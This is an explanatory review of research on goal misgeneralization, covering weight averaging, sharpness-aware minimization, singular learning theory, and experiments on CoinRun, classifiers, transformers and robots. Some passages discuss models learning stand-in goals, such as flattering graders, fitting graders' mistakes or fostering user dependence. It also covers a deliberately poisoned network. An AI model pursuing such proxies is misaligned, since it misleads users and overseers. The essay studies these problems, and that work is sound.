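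The last objection builds on Cha and colleagues' finding that adding SAM to averaging does not help, even though SAM flattens the minima. When the researchers averaged 20 separate runs, using SAM in each run lowered accuracy on the art images from 67.3% to 66.7%. As Cha and colleagues suspected, copies taken from a SAM run made mistakes that were more alike than those of copies from an ordinary run. In the decomposition, this similarity raises the covariance, which leaves less error for averaging to cancel.

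These are good reasons to think that flatness is not the main cause of the gains on new domains. It may still contribute, since SAM beat ordinary training on average across the five DomainBed benchmarks. The comparison also measures flatness by total curvature, which Dinh and colleagues showed can change while the network's behaviour stays the same.

### What this implies for CoinRun

Ramé and colleagues studied image classifiers, so applying their result to an agent's goal is an inference that their experiments don't test. In CoinRun, every run would train on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end. If going right is also easier to learn than finding the coin, most runs will learn to go right. The wrong goal is then mostly a bias that the runs share, and averaging would preserve it.

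Levels with a moved coin never appear in training, so the error can be described in two ways. It comes from unfamiliar inputs if we compare whole images, and from a correlation shift if we compare features, because the coin is no longer always at the right-hand end. Both belong to the bias term, so averaging cannot cancel the error in either case.

A linear example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent chooses between two directions by taking a weighted sum of two cues, the coin and the wall. Each cue is +1 if it points in the coin's direction and −1 if it points the other way, and the agent moves toward the coin if the sum is positive. Across runs, the weight on the coin has a mean of 0.2 and the weight on the wall has a mean of 0.8, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3.

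In training, the cues agree, so the score is the sum of the two weights. Its mean is 1, and nearly every agent goes the right way. When the cues conflict, the score is the coin's weight minus the wall's:

mean = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6

variance = 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18

The mean score is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.42, so zero is about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 92% of single runs choose the wall. Averaging the weights of ten runs leaves the mean unchanged but cuts the variance from 0.18 to 0.018, so the averaged model chooses the wall almost every time. The model is linear, so there is no distance term.

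If the target score is +1, the squared bias is 1.6² = 2.56. The table also includes the opposite case, with mean weights of 0.8 on the coin and 0.2 on the wall.

| Runs | Mean score in conflict | Variance | Chance of choosing the coin | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Most runs favour the wall* | | | | |
| One run | −0.6 | 0.18 | 8% | 2.74 |
| Average of ten | −0.6 | 0.018 | under 0.01% | 2.58 |
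| *Most runs favour the coin* | | | | |
| One run | +0.6 | 0.18 | 92% | 0.34 |
| Average of ten | +0.6 | 0.018 | over 99.99% | 0.18 |

So averaging makes the more common goal almost certain, whether that is the intended goal (the coin) or the unintended one (the wall). It removes the 8% of runs that would have pursued the other goal.

Testing on levels like those in training would not reveal the difference, because averaging cuts the expected squared error on them by 90%, from 0.18 to 0.018, in both cases. When the cues conflict and most runs favour the wall, averaging cuts the error by only 6%.

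### When runs rely on different false cues

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, they argue that averaging can help even when every network relies on false cues, as long as the networks rely on different ones.

The work started from an unexpected result in WiSE-FT. On shifted versions of ImageNet, the averaged model correctly labelled many images that both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model got wrong. This should not happen if averaging only lets one model correct the other.

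They explain it with an example. Suppose that in training, camels are brown and stand on sand, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and dogs are black and stand on a floor. One network learns to use the animal's shape and the background, and another learns shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass:

| Network | Score for dog | Score for cow | Score for camel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
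| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average of the two networks gives the correct answer even though each network alone is wrong, because shape counts toward the correct answer in both, while the false cues count toward two different wrong answers.

Lin and colleagues work this out for a simplified model with three classes. Each of two networks uses two reliable features and three false cues, and the networks share no features. In testing, each false cue breaks with probability p and then points to a random class. The false cues in one network outvote its two reliable features only if all three point to the same wrong class. In the average, at least five of the six false cues must do so to outvote the four reliable features, which is much less likely. With p = 0.9, accuracy in their simulation rose from 86.6% for one network to 97.4% for the average.

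They also tested the idea on digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch matched the digit. In one version of the dataset, each patch had its own colour code and could break independently, which gave the networks 32 false cues to choose from. In the other version, all 32 patches always had the same colour, so there was only one. With p = 0.8, the results were:

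| Networks averaged | Accuracy with 32 false cues (%) | Accuracy with one false cue (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 62.0 | 27.8 |
| 16 | 64.9 | 27.8 |

When there were many false cues, different networks learned different subsets of them, and averaging the networks' outputs helped a great deal. When there was only one, they all learned it, and averaging had no effect. The experiments averaged outputs rather than weights because there was no suitable pretrained model to keep the networks' weights close together.

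The results can still fit the decomposition if the random seed determines which false cues a network learns, because the resulting errors then differ between runs and count as variance. WiSE-FT, which averages a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version, fits less easily because the decomposition assumes that all the networks come from the same training procedure. Variation in the false cues that networks learn may also explain why averaging helped on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R despite their correlation shift, since natural photographs contain many cues.

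The cue fails differently in the two sets of digit experiments, though. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a broken cue points to a random class, so the false cues scatter and can cancel one another. In the hardest ColoredMNIST test, the cue reverses and usually points to the wrong class. Averaging can't cancel such a cue if every network shares it.

Averaging weights could even strengthen a shared cue. In a simplified two-layer model, Lin and colleagues compare a feature that both networks learned with one that only one learned. Averaging the outputs gives the shared feature twice the influence of the unshared one, while averaging the weights gives it four times as much, because the twofold advantage applies in each layer. This helps if the networks mainly share reliable features, which Lin and colleagues conjecture is usual, but hurts if they mainly share a false cue.

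Overconfidence can also keep averaging from cancelling a model's errors. Fine-tuned CLIP was right on only 37% of the images in one shifted test set, but its average confidence was over 70%, so its mistakes had too much influence on the average. When the researchers fine-tuned it in ways that reduced overconfidence, the averaged model's accuracy across five shifted sets rose from 63.0% to 64.9%. By analogy, one model that strongly favours a wrong goal could dominate an average with several models that weakly favour the right one.

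For the argument to carry over to goals, every run would have to give some weight to the intended goal, and the runs' stand-ins would have to lead to different behavior when they conflict with it. If ten agents each put a weight of 0.4 on the coin and 0.6 on a different stand-in, their average puts 0.4 on the coin and 0.06 on each stand-in, so the coin outweighs each of them. If all ten have the same stand-in, it keeps its weight of 0.6 in the average and outweighs the coin.

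Experiments with a maze game suggest that both situations occur. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels. The researchers then replaced the line with two new objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. They measured skill separately by counting steps, which averaged about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one.

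Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. If the designer had wanted lines, most runs would share the same wrong goal. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most kept their skill. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and the researchers suspect that agents that had learned to detect red chose the gem, while those that had learned to detect green chose the line.

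So whether runs with the same training share a wrong goal can depend on which conflict they face. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not average their agents, and an average might have had no skill at all because each agent started from different random weights. Post-training runs are easier to average because they usually start from the same pretrained model. But they often share training data too, which makes them more likely to learn the same stand-in for the intended goal. Experiments that merge misaligned language models test this more directly.

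## Whether the intended goal occupies the wider region

Averaging makes the model more likely to end up with the goal that most runs learn, so its effect depends largely on which goal that is. Training may favor wide regions of weight space, and methods such as SAM are designed to strengthen that bias. This would help if the intended goal occupied a wider region than its proxies, and hurt if it occupied a narrower one. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, can be used to calculate how much advantage a wider region has and how easily a small difference in loss can cancel it.

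### Measuring width by volume

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory over more than two decades. It measures width by volume. Take a solution and all the nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks toward zero, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as:

volume(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) define it so that the volume falls by a factor of 2^λ each time the allowed extra loss halves. That factor is 1,024 if λ is 10 and 4,096 if λ is 12. A low λ means many settings remain almost as good as the best one, even under a strict limit on the loss.

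In the toy network with one weight and loss ½aw², the loss is within ε of its minimum when |w| is below √(2ε/a). The width of this interval is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss were w⁴, the width would be proportional to the fourth root of ε, and λ would be ¼. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. When the loss curves upward like ½aw² in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks λ can be much smaller, because some weight changes don't affect the output and others can be cancelled by changes elsewhere.

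So λ and sharpness measure different things. The two toy valleys, with a = 1 and a = 100, both have λ = ½, although the first is ten times as wide at every ε. The difference in width appears in the constant c. λ also avoids the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues raised. In the earlier two-weight example, both settings lie on a curve of zero-loss settings, and λ is ½ at both. A method that lowers sharpness, such as SAM, therefore doesn't necessarily lower λ.

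### What width is worth

The theory uses Bayesian inference to relate a region's volume to its probability. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weight settings before any data arrive, and multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability it assigns to the data. If the loss L is the average of −ln(probability of the correct answer) over n examples, the multiplier is e^(−nL). Adding up the results over a region gives a total, Z. The region's free energy is −ln Z, so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

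Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give the standard approximation for large n:

free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here L is the loss at the best point in the region. A rough derivation takes three steps:

1. A setting whose loss is higher than the best by much more than 1/n contributes almost nothing, because its multiplier is exponentially smaller.
2. The settings that matter are therefore those with ε of about 1/n, and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, or n^(−λ).
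3. Multiplying this volume by e^(−nL) gives Z. Taking −ln Z gives nL + λ ln n, plus terms that grow more slowly or not at all, including one for the constant c.

Suppose two solutions have equal loss on a million examples, and λ is 10 for the wider one and 12 for the narrower one. Their free energies differ by 2 ln(10⁶), or about 27.6, so the wider solution is favoured by about 10¹² to 1. But the two would be equally probable if the narrower solution's loss were lower by only about 0.000028 per example (27.6 divided by a million).

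The balance changes with the amount of data because nL grows much faster than λ ln n. The table gives the odds for the same two values of λ.

| Training examples | Equal loss | Narrower solution's loss lower by 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10⁸ to 1 for the wider | 4 × 10⁷ to 1 for the wider |
| 100,000 | 10¹⁰ to 1 for the wider | 5 × 10⁵ to 1 for the wider |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹² to 1 for the wider | 3 × 10³¹ to 1 for the narrower |

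In the last column, the preference switches at about 250,000 examples.

Suppose the wider solution pursues a stand-in for the intended goal, and the narrower one pursues the intended goal itself. The two behave identically on nearly all of the million examples, but the goals conflict on a few. On those, the model with the intended goal is almost certain of the correct answer, while the model with the stand-in gives it a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. Six such examples add up to a loss of 27.6, which cancels the wider solution's advantage of 10¹² to 1. A seventh would make the intended goal 100 times as probable as the stand-in.

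This suggests why small changes to the data can have large effects, as moving a few coins did in CoinRun. (The formula does not apply directly to CoinRun agents, because they learn by reinforcement.) It also means that six examples that reward the stand-in could be as harmful as six good examples are helpful.

### Bayesian inference and gradient descent

All of this describes Bayesian inference, which considers every setting of the weights, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through weight space. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent does not necessarily reach the most probable weights. They hypothesize that later training steps behave like larger values of n, so training might pass through a simple, less accurate solution before reaching a complicated, more accurate one.

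They cite one experiment in which this seems to happen. Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers to work out a linear relationship from examples in the input. The networks first approached a wider solution that generalized, with a lower estimated λ, and then moved to one that had memorized the training tasks, with a higher λ. This order fits the theory, but in this case the wider solution was also the one a developer would want, and longer training moved the networks away from it.

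Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training real networks probably does not amount to sampling from the Bayesian distribution. In a valley with steep and shallow directions, for example, gradient descent settles exponentially faster along the steep ones, so it does not spread out as Bayesian sampling would require. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to its volume, which is a weaker claim.

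The preference for large regions may depend on the training algorithm. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam, a popular algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight, may weaken this preference somewhat, while SAM does the opposite. If so, odds such as 10¹² to 1 are a better guide to which region training favors than to how strongly it favors it.

### Wide regions and simple solutions

The usual reason to expect wide regions to contain good solutions is that they contain simple ones. One definition of simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to specify something. Suppose someone has to specify the weight of a toy network, which lies between −1 and 1, precisely enough to keep the loss below 0.005. In the wide valley, any value between −0.1 and 0.1 will do. That is a tenth of the range, which takes about 3.3 bits to specify. In the narrow valley, the value has to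 lie between −0.01 and 0.01, which takes about 6.6 bits. A thousand such weights would take about 3,300 more bits in narrow valleys than in wide ones.

Free energy can be read the same way, as a description length. The term nL is the length of the data's description given the model, and λ ln n is roughly the length of the model's own description. A more complicated model reduces the total only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. The odds of 10¹² to 1 in the worked example correspond to a difference of about 40 bits.

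But "simple" here means simple for a particular network to represent, which may have little to do with the length of the English description. The CoinRun agents learned to go right even though "get the coin" is a short phrase.

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume of the region around a trained network's weights where its outputs stay nearly the same. They measured how far the weights could move in random directions before the outputs changed by more than a small fixed amount, then used these distances to estimate the probability that random initial weights would land in the region. Most random directions miss the long, flat ones that account for nearly all the volume, so the simple version of this estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They reduced this error by sampling flat directions more often. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights,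 the estimated probability was about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

They also compared an ordinary image classifier with one they had trained to generalize badly. Both had 3.4 million weights and learned from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the second, "poisoned" network, they added a loss term that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images. This network still did well on the ordinary training images, but worse on new ones.

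By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume. It had the larger volume for much of the run, until about 30,000 steps, when its performance on ordinary test images and on the poison images began to diverge strongly. The final difference was visible even when the researchers measured volume using only training images on which the two networks behaved alike. A developer could therefore, in principle, detect this kind of bad generalization without the images that expose it.

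This is the closest result here to a volume measurement for a network trained to misgeneralize, but it doesn't carry over easily to goals. The poisoned network has to learn an arbitrary set of mistakes in addition to the normal task, so it unsurprisingly takes more bits to describe. But an agent that always moves right has learned something simpler than an agent that looks for a coin. If the smaller volume reflects the complexity of the mistakes, as Scherlis and Belrose's account implies, a simple wrong goal like that could just as well have the larger volume.

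The estimates also don't show how much of the difference λ could explain. For small changes in output, volume shrank at about the rate expected in an ordinary curved valley, where λ is half the number of weights. If that holds for both networks, the difference must come mainly from the constant c, as it does for the two toy valleys. The free energy approximation omits this constant, which can have a very large effect when there are millions of weights.

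### Two rules that fit the same data

Wang and Murfet tested whether changing λ changes what a network learns. They trained small transformers to decide whether a sequence of brackets is properly nested, as in (()()), using a dataset from earlier work by Li and colleagues. The training data contained no sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as ))((, so a network could get every example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The excluded sequences show which rule a network has learned, because only a network that relies on counting accepts them.

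Most of the networks learned to count, though some learned nesting. Average accuracy on the excluded sequences was 31%.

The researchers then looked for training examples that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. Sequences that were nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as (()()))), raised λ for networks that checked nesting and left it almost unchanged for networks that counted. Both rules correctly reject these sequences, so adding more of them gives neither rule an advantage in loss. When Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks with more such examples, all 100 learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.4%.

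They also tried to push networks toward nesting by adding sequences with almost equal counts, which were supposed to raise λ for the counting rule. The sequences instead lowered λ for both rules, but much more for nesting, so the difference between the two values still moved in the intended direction. Average accuracy rose to 49.7%.

| Training data | Effect on λ | Average accuracy on excluded sequences (%) |
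| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | – | 31.0 |
| More almost-nested sequences | Rose for nesting | 0.4 |
| More almost-equal sequences | Fell, mostly for nesting | 49.7 |

The two rules resemble an intended goal and its stand-in. Both fit all the data, yet which one the networks learned shifted the way the theory predicts. This does not prove that width caused the shift, since the added examples could also have changed how quickly gradient descent finds each rule. The results also give a reason not to take the Bayesian odds literally. With equal loss and 100,000 examples, a difference of just 1 in λ should give odds of 100,000 to 1, but on the original data some networks learned one rule and some learned the other.

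The width of a rule's region depended on the training data, so in post-training there may be no general answer to whether the intended goal occupies a wider region than its stand-ins. The intervention that worked was again a change to the data. Wang and Murfet did not use SAM or averaging, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a stronger general preference for width would have favoured nesting.

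### Whether human values are simple

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the preference for simplicity to work against human values. In their hypothetical example, a constitution and thousands of pages of detail single out one way of behaving as the best. Following all of it requires many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A shortcut that complies in most cases could be much simpler, so training could select it even though the training data correctly favour the intended behaviour. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone or robot might make this worse, since compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

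In the worked example, the shortcut has λ = 10 and the intended behaviour has λ = 12. The shortcut is favoured if following the specification's finer points lowers the loss by less than 0.000028 per example, which could easily happen if the cases that separate the two behaviours are rare. In this argument, more data helps the intended behaviour as long as those cases keep appearing at the same rate. Adding a few examples chosen because the behaviours differ on them also helps. *You Are What You Eat* is a position paper and does not measure λ for any set of values, so it is an assumption that the shortcut has the lower λ.

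Another pessimistic argument is that many goals would produce good behaviour in training and only a few of them match the intended one, so training will probably produce one of the others. In 2024, Nora Belrose, who also worked on the volume estimates, and Quintin Pope objected that by the same reasoning, neural networks should always overfit, because far more functions fit only the training data than also fit new data. Yet trained networks often generalize. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that this objection refutes only arguments that count functions. He said a proper count has to reflect how training selects among functions, for example by counting weight settings, because simple functions correspond to more of them.

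Counting weight settings means comparing volumes, which can favour either the intended goal or the wrong ones. If each wrong goal has λ = 12 and the intended goal has λ = 10, it takes 10¹² wrong goals to match the volume of the intended one. If instead a thousand wrong goals also have λ = 10, they are together a thousand times as probable as the intended one. We can therefore conclude little from the number of wrong goals without knowing how wide their regions are.

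The optimistic case starts from pretraining. Beren Millidge argues that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, partly because it is usually easier to know what people want than to bring it about. A person who could not design a vaccine can still recognize that a safe, effective one would be good. In a comment on another post, as beren, Millidge adds that language models already represent human values very well as concepts, so fine-tuning only has to give those values priority rather than build them from scratch. Millidge accepts that an arbitrary morality absent from human text would be different.

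If this is right, the relevant description length is the number of bits needed to point to a concept. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, however complicated the concept is. If building a stand-in from scratch took 60 bits, the intended values would have a 40-bit advantage, the same 10¹² to 1 ratio as before.

But pretraining also supplies concepts for many of the stand-ins for the intended goal. Human text is full of flattery, people telling their superiors what they want to hear, and work that only looks finished. If "be honest" and "say what the grader likes" each take 20 bits to specify, width favours neither, and which one the model learns depends on the training examples. So the argument gives a good reason to doubt that complexity puts human values at a large disadvantage, but it doesn't show that they have an advantage over goals that are just as familiar from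 text. A model can also represent a value accurately, and use it to predict what people will do, without acting on it.

Two recent experiments suggest that the starting point matters, though neither measures width. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models between pretraining and fine-tuning on artificial documents about a specification of how the model should behave. Models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. This is what one would expect if the documents made one set of values easier for fine-tuning to reach.

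The effect may not generalize far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that for one model, training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI changed behaviour in situations similar to the documents, but the difference faded in less similar ones. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, models trained on the two kinds of document scored about the same.

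### When the wrong goal has the lower loss

The optimistic argument also depends on the training data rewarding the intended values. In *Alignment By Default*, johnswentworth considers what happens if they do so only approximately. The post gives a roughly 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values. A model later trained on human feedback might adopt this representation, since it predicts the feedback well. But feedback is an imperfect measure of what people value, and a model could score better by learning exactly how the feedback was produced, including the graders' mistakes. The data therefore have to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the details of the grading. johnswentworth doubts that there has to be a level of data quality that meets both conditions, and puts the chance of the whole path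 working at about 10%.

The last column of the table gives a rough picture of this window. If the wider solution is human values, which the model already represents, and the narrower one is a detailed model of the graders with a loss lower by 0.0001, then human values are favored up to about 250,000 examples and the model of the graders is favored after that. A stronger preference for width would help in this case, because it would keep the model from fitting the graders' mistakes for longer. In the case that worries Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, the same preference would do harm, because the shortcut is the wider solution and the model has to fit the data more closely to reach the intended goal. A developer would have to know which situation applied before using flatness to improve a model's values.

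Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thinks the training data usually favour something other than the intended values. In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), Bushnaq gives the example of a model with something like human empathy. During training on mathematics problems, it might spend some of its reasoning on whether solving them is the best thing to do. A model with a stranger goal that fits better with endless calculation would get a slightly lower loss. Human feedback may likewise reward agreeableness more than sincerity.

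In the formula, this objection concerns L rather than λ. Suppose, optimistically, that the intended values occupy a region wide enough to give them odds of 10¹² to 1 in their favour. Six examples in a million would cancel that advantage if graders chose a flattering answer on each, and a model with the intended values gave that answer a probability of 1%. More data of the same kind makes the problem worse, because the loss term grows in proportion to n. Better grading, or examples that specifically penalize flattery, would address the cause.

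According to Bushnaq, skills don't have the same problem, because general ability lowers the loss in almost any training environment. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records would still learn a lot, and even cheating a good grading system takes skill. So most low-loss solutions will be competent, whatever their goals. Width and small differences in loss then help determine which goals the model learns, and an error in the data can change those goals while leaving the model's competence intact.

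Bushnaq also argues that a model can correct factual errors after training more readily than unintended values. Suppose a model has learned that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. When it uses a wrong answer in a calculation for a bridge, the result will conflict with other facts, and a capable model can find the mistake and correct it. Now suppose a model has learned to be nice but also to make people dependent on it. If it notices this, whether it tries to change depends on what it already values, because wanting people to be dependent doesn't conflict with any fact in the way a wrong answer does.

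This argument does not depend on λ or the loss, so a wider region would not answer it. At most, width could make a goal less likely to change when the weights change, which would protect a wrong goal as well as a right one. Researchers have since measured this kind of stability in broadly misaligned models. Bushnaq allows that a model might want to have the values its trainers intended, which would give it a reason to correct itself. But training would first have to instil that desire, which would compete with stand-ins such as wanting the trainers' approval.

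## Experiments that separate the goal from the skill in classifiers and robots

Theory does not settle whether a preference for flat regions would favour the intended goal or a stand-in. The earlier experiments on this question, from 2022 to 2024, used classifiers. A classifier has no goal in the sense that a CoinRun agent does, but when several cues give the same answer in its training data, researchers can test which one it uses. By 2026, researchers were running similar tests on robots and language models.

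### Text classifiers in separate basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared 100 copies of BERT, an early language model. Other researchers had fine-tuned the copies to judge whether one sentence implies another, using the same data and changing only the random seed. A network can do well on this task by checking whether the two sentences use the same words. A diagnostic test called HANS contains pairs on which that shortcut fails, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat".

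Juneja and colleagues looked for barriers on the straight line between each pair of copies and grouped the copies by barrier height. They found two groups, with 12 copies in the smaller one.

| Test | Larger group (%) | Smaller group (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sentence pairs | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| Pairs with the same words but no implication | 30.1 | 9.6 |

The groups differ by half a point on ordinary pairs but by 20 points on the diagnostic ones. A copy's basin predicted its diagnostic score far better than its sharpness did, which is evidence against the idea that flatter minima correspond to better rules.

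However, the networks in both basins failed to learn the intended rule. Even the better group was wrong on most of the diagnostic pairs, where guessing would score 50%. That group also tended to do worse when the second sentence was a grammatical unit of the first, as in "If the dog barked, the cat ran" and "The dog barked". Juneja and colleagues conclude that networks in the smaller group treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger group use grammar but take shortcuts with it.

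The link between basins and rules has limits. On another task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, ordinary scores separated the groups more cleanly than diagnostic scores did, so a model's basin may partly reflect its general quality. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer, did better on the diagnostic pairs and showed no clear groups.

Averaging the weights of networks from both groups can produce a network on the loss barrier between them, which may be why soups helped less with text than with images. Averaging within a group avoids the barrier, but the networks in a group tend to share a shortcut. Blends of two word-matching networks had a lower loss on the diagnostic pairs than either network alone, but their accuracy did not consistently rise, probably because they gave the same wrong answers with less confidence.

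### Fine-tuning that leaves the old cue in place

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied the same link in image classifiers. They added a false cue to some CIFAR-10 training images: a small box whose position indicated the correct class. After training a network on these images, they fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes, as a developer might to remove the false cue.

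The table gives the results when 60% of the original training images had a box. In the last row, the researchers swapped the picture but kept the box, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the box. The last column is for a method they designed to change the cue.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Connectivity-based fine-tuning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the matching position | 98.4 | 71.5 |
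| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Matching box, different picture | 83.4 | 8.75 |

The two networks looked equally good on clean images, but the ordinary one still followed the box whenever there was one, even when the picture showed something else. The clean images had no boxes, so relying on boxes never hurt the network's performance on those images.

Lubana and colleagues propose that two low-loss networks rely on different cues if there is a barrier on the straight line between them, even after allowing for reorderings of neurons that leave a network's behaviour unchanged. In their experiments, fine-tuning at a low or medium learning rate usually left the network connected to its starting point and still using the box. A high learning rate could move it across a barrier and change the cue it used, but risked damaging what it had learned in pretraining.

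Their method deliberately creates such a barrier by adding two terms to the usual loss on clean images. The first raises the loss at points between the old and new weights, up to a limit. The second makes the network's internal representation of each class similar with and without boxes. Both terms use images that contain the false cue, so the developer must know which cue to remove.

Keeping a model in its pretrained basin during post-training should help preserve a correct cue it learned in pretraining, but also a wrong one that post-training was supposed to remove.

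### What SAM changes inside a classifier

Neither of those studies trained networks to be flat, but Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) did in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*. They measured how well the networks represented two cues that agreed on most or all of the training examples. To do this, they froze each network and fitted a simple new classifier, called a probe, to its internal representation. The probe's data contained every combination of the two cues equally often, so the probe could not use one cue to predict the other.

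| Dataset and cue | Probe error, ordinary training (%) | Probe error, SAM (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Faces (CelebA)* | | |
| Hair colour, the intended cue | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| Gender, the correlated cue | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| *Birds (Waterbirds)* | | |
| Bird type, the intended cue | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Background, the correlated cue | 21.8 | 19.7 |

SAM improved the representation of all four cues. On CelebA, it reduced the error for gender by 5.8 points and for hair colour by 2.2, so the unwanted cue, gender, improved more. Two artificial datasets that pair one image with another showed a similar pattern, except where the error was already close to zero.

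Springer and colleagues explain the effect without relying on flatness. In their toy network, the output is a weighted sum of an easy feature and a hard one. Suppose both weights are 1 and, on one training example, the easy feature contributes 2.4 toward the correct answer and the hard one only 0.7. Their simplified SAM perturbs only these two weights. With a radius of 0.5, the worst perturbation lowers the easy feature's weight to 0.52 and the hard feature's to 0.86, because the loss is more sensitive to the weight of the feature that contributes more.

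This makes the network less sure of an answer it already gets right, so the example counts about three times as much in the update that follows as it would in ordinary training. It also gives the hard feature a larger share of that update than the easy one. When Springer and colleagues built both effects into ordinary training by hand, they matched the benefit of the simplified SAM in the toy network.

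The probes measure what a network represents, which can differ from what it uses to choose an answer. Better representations would make a network easier to correct, since a developer could retrain just its last layer. The retraining would require examples in which the two cues disagree.

### Robots that ignore a new instruction

The closest direct test of flatness and goals is the robot study by Zhang and Bisk. The intended goal is to do what the instruction asks, and the stand-in is to do whatever the robot did in that scene during training. In their notation, a robot that is blind to instructions behaves like this:

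π(a | o, l′) ≈ π(a | o)

Here π is the probability of an action a, o is what the robot sees, and l′ is a new instruction. The formula means that the new instruction barely affects the robot's actions.

They worked with π0.5, a robot model that joins a pretrained vision-language model to an "action head", which produces movements. They fine-tuned it for 30,000 steps on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO collection and tested it on 138 tasks from three benchmarks, which give the robot new instructions in scenes from its training. The robot attempted each task 50 times, and an attempt counted as successful only if the robot completed the new task.

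#### The headline figures

Zhang and Bisk report that success improved by 60.2% (16 percentage points) on LIBERO-PRO, 55.9% (13.7 points) on LangGap and 217% (28.7 points) on LIBERO-CF. The percentages and point gains are consistent only if they compare the default model with one trained with both SAM and weight averaging.

Even then, the LIBERO-CF percentage is inconsistent with the other two. The combined method succeeded in 53.3% of attempts on that benchmark, a gain of 28.7 points, so the default model must have succeeded in 24.6%. The new rate is 217% of the old one, which is an improvement of 117%. The other two percentages are correctly calculated as improvements.

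A bigger problem with using these figures as evidence about flatness is that the default model also had a higher learning rate. The table separates the two changes. Its first row is calculated from the reported gains, and the other rows all use the same lower learning rate.

| Training method | Sharpness | LIBERO-PRO (%) | LangGap (%) | LIBERO-CF (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | – | about 27 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
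| Lower learning rate | 0.022 | 35.6 | 33.2 | 48.5 |
| With weight decay | 0.021 | 37.7 | 34.4 | 48.7 |
| With averaging | 0.015 | 34.6 | 35.1 | 46.4 |
| With SAM | 0.010 | 42.2 | 35.5 | 51.4 |
| With SAM and averaging | 0.012 | 43.6 | 38.2 | 53.3 |

Lowering the learning rate accounted for about half of the total gain on LIBERO-PRO, nearly two-thirds on LangGap and more than four-fifths on LIBERO-CF. At the same learning rate, SAM added 6.6, 2.3 and 2.9 points, respectively.

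If the tasks are split roughly evenly between the benchmarks, each of these differences has a standard error of up to about 1.4 points from chance variation between attempts. The LIBERO-PRO gain is well above that, but the other two are less certain. Differences between training runs could add more noise, and the results table has only one figure per method.

#### Whether flatness explains the gain

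Their sharpness score is 100 times the usual measure divided by one plus the loss, which makes models with different losses easier to compare.

SAM produced the flattest model and the largest gain in success of any single method. Averaging reduced sharpness more than half as much as SAM, but changed success by −1.0, +1.9 and −2.1 points on the three benchmarks. Weight decay hardly changed sharpness, yet it did better than averaging on two of the three. Adding averaging to SAM made the model slightly sharper and improved success on all three benchmarks.

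Weight averaging changed the robot's average success rate only slightly, but it had larger effects on particular sets of tasks. On LIBERO-PRO tasks that require picking out an object by its position, success rose from 51.6% to 63.4%. On another set of tasks from the same benchmark, it fell from 38.4% to 25.4%.

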